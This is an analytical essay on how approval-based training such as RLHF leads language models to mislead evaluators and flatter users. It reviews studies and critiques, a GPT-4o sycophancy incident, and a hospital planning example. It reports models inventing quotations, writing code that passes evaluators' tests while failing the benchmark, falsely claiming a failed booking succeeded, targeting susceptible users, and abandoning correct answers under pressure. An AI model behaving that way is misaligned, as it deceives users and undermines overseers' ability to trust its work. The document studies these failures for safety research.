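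The evaluators were reasonably careful. The 35 people who judged the reading answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the researchers had dropped ten others after a practice round. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They could write and run their own tests, and a correct verdict given with full confidence paid $9, while a wrong one paid $1.

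Evaluators had only ten minutes for each program and three for each reading answer. They could see the whole passage, but three minutes is enough to read perhaps a fifth of it. They rated their confidence that the answer was right on a five-point scale, and any rating above 50% counted as acceptance. They didn't know which model had produced an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

### What the evaluators accepted

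| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to figures from the experiment cited in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape a model's behaviour. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

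The paper's abstract reports that the false-acceptance rate rose by 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. The first rise, from 41.0% to 65.1%, is a relative increase of 59%.

Wen and colleagues computed the false-acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Otherwise the rate could have risen just because the model had learned to solve the easy problems. The restriction is especially useful for the reading questions, which have only two options. The model must have picked the same wrong answer both times, so only its argument can have changed.

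The restriction doesn't show how the arguments changed. RLHF may have taught the model new ways to persuade, or it may just have made clumsy arguments rarer. The selection formula predicts that the second change alone would raise the rate.

It also leaves fewer questions to measure. In each setting, the researchers drew 200 of the 250 questions from those the model got right both times or wrong both times, balancing the two groups. If the split was even, each false-acceptance rate comes from about 100 questions. The rise in programming would then be about 2.7 standard errors, treating the verdicts as independent. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

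Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators made less effort after RLHF. On the reading questions, people used the full three minutes for both models. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049.

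The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and the false-acceptance rate rose much less than in the main experiment. The effect therefore depends on the choice of reward, not on reinforcement learning alone. On the reading questions, part of the difference arises because the study counted "unsure" verdicts as not accepting the answer. Evaluators often chose "unsure" because this reward did nothing to improve the models' arguments, which were often unconvincing.

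### How wrong answers became convincing

The models' answers contained made-up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or even supported the other answer, but afterward it looked like something a careful person would cite. For a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model's argument for the wrong answer included invented quotations full of economic estimates. The evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported the answer.

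The arguments also became more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained model stuck to its answer, and its logical mistakes were harder to find. Some of this is just better writing, but it misled people because RLHF made wrong answers more consistent without correcting them, so evaluators lost a useful sign that the model was wrong.

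In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. One of the trained model's programs passed four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to predict anything about the evaluators, is that training rewarded programs for passing easy tests and people mostly write easy tests.

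The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The original model's program was structured clearly enough for an evaluator to notice that it had missed a condition. The evaluator couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they tested it three times, and it passed each time. The trained model's programs contained fewer lines that could crash on unusual inputs, which evaluators tended to look for first.

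The hospital's IT manager relies on a similar shortcut when she looks for a rollback step.

### Why a probe for deception found nothing

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built one in 2024 to detect a "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe compared the model's activations on two versions of a question about whether it was a helpful AI, one answered yes and the other no. The difference gave a direction, and the probe scored each new program by how far the model's activations on it pointed that way.

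The method reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and searched over its settings, but the probe still did little better than guessing on their own model.

This is what one would expect if the model didn't represent its wrong programs as wrong, but it is weak evidence for that. The sleeper agent may have been easy to detect because the trigger alone can change its activations, and another method might have found a difference between right and wrong programs in the RLHF model. The result does show that a detector's success on deliberately trained deception is a poor guide to whether it will catch errors that approval training has made convincing.

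*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models trained with reinforcement learning to persuade. The study collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and tested whether each version of the model could recognize them as false. Later versions classified more of the fabrications as true, and every version did worse when it was back in its persuasive role. Because training made the models worse at recognizing their own fabrications, a probe has less to detect. However, the later fabrications were also easier to recognize. Wen and colleagues' evaluators found the opposite, so training for persuasion doesn't always produce subtler falsehoods.

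### What the code showed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenged the experiment. When they reran the code for the reading questions with the general reward, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

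This may be because the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and in 86 to 88% of cases it judged that the shortened one no longer contained enough to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage.

A policy in this position can learn little about answering correctly, because it usually lacks the necessary text and the reward model can't recognize a correct answer. It can still earn more reward by arguing better for whichever multiple-choice answer it has picked. Chandna and colleagues therefore argue that the setup pushed the model towards sophistry, so the result is an example of the deliberately produced sophistry that the original paper had contrasted with its own findings.

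In the general-reward setup, they next replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and gave the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the prompts. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages.

| | Passage for the policy | Passage for the reward model | Accuracy before and after RLHF |
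|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (Llama 2) | First 482 tokens | None | about 52% → about 50% |
| New model and prompts only | Heavily shortened | None | stayed close to chance |
| New model and prompts, full passages | Full | Full | 49% → 72% |

In the corrected run, training reward and accuracy rose together. The critique's main text reports that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while its appendix reports 36% to 70% and doesn't explain the difference. The 36% probably counts unfinished answers as wrong, since it is below chance on a two-option question and, according to the appendix, early in training the model sometimes ran out of space before answering. Both final figures are far above any accuracy in the original experiment.

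The programming setup had milder problems. The code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which truncated about 35% of them according to the critique's summary, or about 30% according to its main text. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code and could explain some of the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the programming effect.

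### How far the critique reaches

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did no human study. Their budget was tight, and each run with full passages took eight high-end processors about three days. They showed that a corrected setup makes the model more accurate, but they didn't measure how often people accept its remaining wrong answers. A model that is 72% accurate still gets 28% of answers wrong, and those errors could be more convincing than before.

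Their strongest conclusion goes further than their evidence. They write that the reward hacking in their simulation was "entirely due" to the missing passages. But the decline in accuracy had already disappeared in the run without full passages, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop it. They acknowledge that they can't tell which one did. They make a fair point that the original result is fragile either way, but this is a different claim from saying that the missing passages were entirely responsible.

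The run without full passages is also weak evidence against unintended sophistry. The critique counts a run as reward hacking only if training reward rises while accuracy falls, but unintended sophistry requires only that approval rise without accuracy rising. Accuracy stayed near chance in this run, so if the training reward rose, as it usually does, the model may well have been learning to argue better for guesses. Testing whether people believed the arguments would have required human evaluators.

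The new prompts also describe an automatic checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the passage, and they tell the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Invented quotations were one of the main ways the original answers misled people. The corrected setup therefore combined access to the passage with this quotation checker, and the run without full passages seems to have kept the checker.

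Wen and colleagues report that training on true correctness made the reading model more accurate. That run probably used the same shortened passages, since the pipeline was otherwise the same. If so, the model could still learn something about which answers were right, although the missing text made this hard. GPT-4o had judged whether the short passages settled the question *unambiguously*, and a model choosing between two options can beat chance with much less evidence than that.

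The claim that the experiment used "standard, innocuous practices" still doesn't hold, and later work has relied on it. *The Policy Cliff* cites the experiment as evidence that a reward model learned from human preferences rewards "human cognitive biases". But a reward model that isn't given the passage can approve a wrong answer without having learned anyone's biases, because it lacks the information needed to identify the error.

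### The reply

In the forum version of the critique, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately used a flawed reward to simulate flawed supervision. They said they hadn't prompted the model to deceive, fine-tuned it on deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving people. They regard intent as a spectrum, so they don't think training against an exploitable reward should automatically count as eliciting misbehaviour on purpose.

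Drawing the line elsewhere would be hard, since every reward model has weaknesses that a policy might exploit. But the reply describes the study as a "model organism", a system built to display a behaviour so that researchers can study it, whereas the paper presented its pipeline as ordinary practice. The reply therefore defends a narrower claim than the one most readers took from the paper.

The researchers said that popular training software often truncates long texts. They added that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid this, but many other companies may not. The problem is therefore realistic but avoidable, since a developer can count how many training questions are still answerable after the cut, as Chandna and colleagues did, and drop the rest.

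The passage missing from the reward model's input is a better test of the two positions. The reply says that leaving it out simulated reviewers who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier studies the reply cites had help, such as a debate between two models or a tool for verifying quotations. The experiment's human evaluators also had the passage and three minutes to search it, so they could catch some invented quotations, while the reward model could catch none. Showing the reward model a few pages of each passage would have imitated time-pressed reviewers more closely.

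The paper partly disclosed this choice, although the critique suggests it didn't. A table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But few readers would have noticed, because the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy a shortened version.

### Reviewers who have all the information

Experiments with AI judges suggest that the effect persists even when the grader has all the information it needs, which would mean that missing information isn't the only cause. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The judge was given the whole problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and only had to grade the final answer as right or wrong.

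The judge accepted more answers as training went on in every pairing for which Wang logged the acceptance rate. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings, and it fell under weaker judges. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, up from about a fifth, and the other judges accepted between 76% and 99% of them. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

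Anyone who did that sum would have rejected the answer. The judge had the information but didn't use it well enough, so complete information doesn't guarantee a good review. In Wang's control runs, which rewarded true correctness, the larger of the two trained models gained 5.4 points. This suggests that it could have improved but mostly didn't when rewarded for the judges' approval. The difference is small, though, and the smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward. These were also tiny models and AI judges, so the percentages are weak evidence about people.

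*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers weaker support because it measured misleading language rather than how often people accepted wrong answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used various graders to train models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The form of an answer carried over much more easily, and in all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions.

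This may explain how a model trained against a reward model could mislead people it had never encountered. An invented statistic about open-access journals is useless for a question about a short story, but a model can learn to support its answers to both with statistics. A planner could likewise learn to write confident rollback steps for every migration. But learning a form can sometimes improve the answers too. When one of Yue and Vance's models learned to answer in full sentences, a third of its previously wrong answers became correct.

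### Which condition would a highly capable planner meet?

The original finding still supports a narrower claim, that RLHF can make people accept more wrong answers when they can't check the answers properly and the model can't easily get them right. Whether this applies to a highly capable planner depends on how its abilities affect each condition.

When given the full passages, GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the reading questions correctly, and models have improved much since. For models this capable, the easiest way to win approval on these questions is usually to give the right answer. The corrected run shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The original experiment is therefore a poor guide to tasks well within a planner's abilities, where approval training will probably improve the plans.

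But people give a better planner harder tasks, ones they couldn't plan themselves. It will be right less often on those tasks, and people will be less able to check its plans. Greater ability reduces the planner's mistakes, but it may make the plans even harder to check, since a plan that draws on five specialities needs a reviewer who understands all five.

Wang's results bear on this only a little. Better judges were fooled less deeply, and a judge's own skill seemed to matter more than its lead over the model it was judging. This suggests that a planner's growing ability might do little harm as long as its reviewers stay good at spotting errors. But with 12 pairings, Wang couldn't separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged. The experiment didn't test a planner much more capable than its reviewers.

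Some information is also unavailable to any planner, however capable. The shortened passages were a mistake in a reading test, because the full text existed and the developers could have supplied it. In the hospital's case, no document says how long the restore takes, because nobody has tried it. A brilliant planner would be in much the same position as the small model with 482 tokens, and so would the manager reviewing its plan. Chandna and colleagues are right that developers should avoid unanswerable questions when they train a model to read, but developers often can't avoid them when they train a model to plan.

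Unlike the reading model, which had to argue for A or B and couldn't say that the text didn't settle the question, a planner can write that nobody has tested the restore. A more capable planner is more likely to notice that gap, so it has a better chance of being honest about it. Whether training preserves that honesty depends on whether reviewers rate a plan lower for including the caveat.

To test this directly, an experiment could give a capable model all the available information, set it tasks it often fails, and let it express uncertainty. People with limited time would judge its answers from before and after it was trained on approval. Until someone runs such an experiment, the increases of 18 to 24 points are best read as evidence that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of its size in today's planners.

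## Why do models trained on approval tell people what they want to hear?

The evaluators who judged answers for Wen and colleagues had no stake in the questions, but people who ask for advice or a plan usually have an opinion already and often reveal it in the request. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, approval training can make a model agree more often, even when the person is wrong. Whether it does depends on which answers the model already gives, how strongly developers optimize for approval, and who rates the answers.

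### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They found four kinds of sycophancy:

- **Biased feedback.** The assistants commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.
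- **Backing down.** When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often gave up correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Biased answers.** Users suggested a wrong answer and added that they were really not sure. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected.
- **Repeated mistakes.** Users credited famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with this in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

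Developers have since replaced these models, but the study also looked for a cause of the behaviour in the human ratings. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A regression on those labels predicted the raters' choices about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

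The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions, had a model write 4,096 persuasive defences of each, and kept the highest-scoring one. Claude 2's reward model scored these defences above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time, partly because a bare correction is so unhelpful. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

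Crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so when they preferred a false response, it was because its argument convinced them, not because they enjoyed being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

Optimization had mixed effects. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made two of the sycophantic behaviours less common, while reinforcement learning made biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF alone does not explain it.

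### When does optimization increase agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition that accounts for such mixed results. They start from the same idealized policy as the selection formula, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Let $g(x,y)$ measure any behaviour, with a value of 1 if an answer shows it and 0 if not. The average of $g$ after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\tau}]$ divided by $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\tau}]$. Subtracting the average before training gives their main theorem:

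$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(g,\, e^{r/\tau}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\tau}\right]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential of the reward across the base policy's answers to that prompt.

For sycophancy, the behaviour is agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Suppose a share $p$ of the base policy's answers agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ among the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average among the correcting ones. The change in the share that agree is then

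$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy almost always corrects the user, so training has little agreement to amplify.

When the penalty weight $\tau$ is large, optimization is weak and $e^{r/\tau}$ is approximately $1 + r/\tau$. The probability of agreeing then changes by about $p(1-p)/\tau$ times the gap between the average reward for agreeing and the average reward for correcting. Weak optimization therefore increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average, which is called the *mean-gap condition*.

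Suppose the hospital's IT manager writes that the old system can export its records overnight, although the supplier's manual says it takes three days. The base policy agrees with her in 30% of its answers and corrects her in the rest. Raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects her 62% of the time, which gives agreement a lead of 0.5 points under the Bradley–Terry model. With $\tau = 1$, agreement rises from 30% to 41%, a gain of 11.4 percentage points, close to the 10.5 that the mean-gap approximation gives. With $\tau = 0.25$, it rises to 76%.

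Under strong optimization, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose instead that every correction scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually warm and fluent, score 4. Agreement now has an average score of only 0.2, so the mean-gap condition predicts less sycophancy. This holds only at first:

| Share of answers that agree | No optimization | Weak | Medium | Strong |
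|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 30% | 26% ($\tau=2$) | 37% ($\tau=1$) | 90% ($\tau=0.5$) |
| Best-of-N | 30% | 7% (N = 4) | 21% (N = 16) | 62% (N = 64) |

A developer who stopped after weak optimization would conclude that this reward model discourages flattery. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few exceptionally well-rated corrections undo an early rise in agreement.

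For best-of-N, their theorem replaces the exponential of the reward with a power of the answer's rank:

$$\mathbb{E}_{N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the warm answers' score from 4 to 400 would leave the best-of-N row unchanged, but it would make RLHF far more sycophantic.

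### How raters' bias becomes part of the reward

The reward model learns to favour agreement from *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

In each pair, $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and the data is unlimited, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. Biased raters therefore produce a reward that favours agreement on average, even if the developers fit the reward model perfectly.

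Because $B$ averages log-odds, it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that for 90% of agreeing answers, raters prefer the answer to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% endorse something plainly dangerous, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09, because the few strong rejections outweigh the many mild preferences. Weak optimization therefore reduces agreement. Stronger optimization reverses this. Once $\tau$ falls below about 10, agreement becomes more common than it was before optimization, because optimization removes the dangerous answers and then multiplies the mildly preferred ones.

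Real preferences never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the paper also bounds how much a poor fit can reduce the reward gap. If the true and predicted preference probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the mean reward gap is at least $B - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With $\delta = 0.1$, an average error of one percentage point lowers this bound by 0.11, so a bias of $B = 0.5$ still ensures that the reward favours agreement. An error of five points lowers it by 0.56, so the same bias no longer ensures this.

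Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are a major cause, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues call this *author-coupled* labelling and conjecture that it makes models more sycophantic than independent rating does, but did not test this.

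### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

The paper's remedy leaves the raters alone and corrects the reward. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, Shapira and colleagues look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing answer:

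$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \tau \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If training would reduce agreement anyway, the penalty is zero. In the first version of the hospital example, it is 0.5, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and returns agreement to 30%. In the second version, with $\tau = 0.5$, a penalty of about 1.5 does the same.

But the penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change which of them training favours. In the second version, the warm and fluent answers grow from 5% of the agreeing answers to more than 99%, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, the planner still agrees with the manager's mistake 30% of the time, as it did before training, but its agreeing answers are far more convincing.

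Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so the paper derives a single penalty for all prompts where the user is wrong. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer supports the user's view through its choice of facts. A policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper doesn't test this correction, but it cites Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

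Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used the question-answering prompts from the 2023 study, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the answers.

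Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrective ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and the largest reward model did no better than the others. Corrective answers scored higher on most prompts, which helps to explain why optimization had mixed effects in 2023. The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain because the two sets of instructions produced different writing styles as well as different positions, and because some prompts, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, have no false belief to correct.

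The researchers then applied best-of-N to answers from a second model. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. Because they used the same reward model to identify these prompts and select the answers, this is mostly a check that the theorem holds outside its idealized setting. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

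### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback.

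The covariance theorem shows how changing the weights on the reward signals could be enough to make the combined reward higher for agreement than for correction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agreement scores 0.3 points lower than correction on the primary signal but 0.5 points higher on user ratings. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined reward is 0.14 points higher for correction. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is 0.02 points higher for agreement, even though the scores on each signal are the same. OpenAI published no measurements that would show which change mattered most.

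OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

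The user trial was a poor check on this change because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, which are much the same as what the new training signal rewarded. If users liked being flattered, flattery would raise scores on both. The expert testers' unease was the only warning, and OpenAI gave it less weight because it was subjective.

After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days and concluded that the behaviour wasn't acceptable. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

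### Why users' ratings are riskier than paid annotators'

User ratings are cheap and plentiful, but they come from the same people who wrote the prompts, and users tend to rate an answer before they see its consequences. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes another difference between users and paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. But the conversation and the model's memory may contain a lot of information about a user, so the model can learn tactics for particular kinds of people.

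In one study, researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users discussed urges such as drug use or violence with a therapy chatbot. When only 2% of the users would reward encouragement to act on these urges, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

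This fits the covariance theorem, which applies to each prompt separately. A prompt includes the information the model has about the user, so the other 98% of users don't cancel out the bias of the 2%. The simulated profiles described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, which made them easy to recognize, but the researchers report that targeting still emerged without such descriptions.

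In another setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

Mixing in safety data also had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests, including two of the sycophancy tests from 2023. But those tests often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible. A good average score is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats a particular reviewer.

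The experiment had no real users, and the simulated ones sometimes rewarded extreme advice. But similar effects appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The 2% result also means the simulation has to be realistic for only a small minority of people.

### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Current models still give in under sustained pressure. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who never concedes and answers each reply with a new argument or emotional appeal. The user started from a false factual premise or a stereotype, with 100 conversations of each kind. A conversation counted as a collapse only if the tested model asserted the user's claim in its own voice, without conditions.

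| Share of conversations that ended in collapse | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include two to eight conversations per model in which the first reply already lacked the right answer, which reflects ignorance rather than sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, and a human annotator agreed with it on 88% of a sample of 100 turns. Few people argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, so these stress-test results are not rates for ordinary use. The five-turn figures are closer to what might happen when a reviewer and a planner discuss a draft.

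Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, they found the correct position still present in 50 to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek described agreement as a lie in its reasoning and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. The researchers conclude that models choose to please the user. The traces make ignorance an unlikely explanation for many collapses, and the DeepSeek case looks closer to deliberate deception than to blind selection. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Williams and colleagues found that approval training had also distorted their models' reasoning, so that it justified whatever earned high ratings.

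Some of this behaviour may come from a stage before training on ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 open models saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, whereas every model with further training did drop answers. Further training begins with fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, so fine-tuning may introduce the habit and RLHF may then amplify it. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Better knowledge alone may therefore not stop a planner from giving in to an insistent reviewer.

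Sycophancy rates from different studies are hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring sycophancy and no research that checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, identified three forms of sycophancy that look very similar in a model's answers but are clearly distinct in its internal activations. Training that reduces one form might leave the others in place.

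A reward that tracks truth more closely reduces sycophancy. In the 2023 study, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. When Claude 2's reward model picked the best answer to each, about 75% of the picks were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have brought this down to about 25%, so the scoring accounted for much of the problem. Explicitly asking for truthfulness in the reward model's input also helped, though much less than a perfect judge would have. These results, like Papadatos and Freedman's, come from selecting among finished answers. Changing a model's weights is harder to control, as the failure of safety data in the therapy experiment shows.

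### Plans built around a favoured option

These studies tested answers and advice, but the mechanism applies readily to plans. The hospital's manager asked for a migration over a weekend. If the clinics can't close at any other time, a good planner should respect that constraint. If the weekend was only her first idea, moving one department at a time over two months might be much safer. A planner trained on the approval of people like her will tend to treat the idea as a constraint, because a plan that delivers what the client asked for looks more responsive than one that departs from the request.

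If a user favoured the weekend before the planner did any work, her approval is weak evidence that it was a good choice. The plan may contain no false statements. If she mentions that she likes one supplier, the planner can detail that supplier's strengths and the others' risks. An agreement detector would struggle to catch this kind of selective emphasis.

The person who asks for a plan is often the one who approves it. If the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues is right, training a planner on that person's approval will make it more sycophantic than training it on the judgments of independent reviewers.

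The design of the 2023 feedback test would also work for plans. A researcher could give a planner the same task several times, changing only which option the client claims to favour. If the recommendation changes to match the client's preference, the planner is being sycophantic.

The same test would not detect the untested restore. The manager has no opinion about how long a restore takes, so the planner has nothing to agree with, and the flaw would appear whichever option she favoured. The errors that Wang's AI judge accepted in school mathematics also did not depend on a reviewer's opinion, nor does a planner's exaggeration of its own work when the reviewer has expressed no view of it. The covariance theorem still covers such cases, because $g$ can stand for any behaviour, including leaving a backup untested, but a penalty on agreement would not reduce them.

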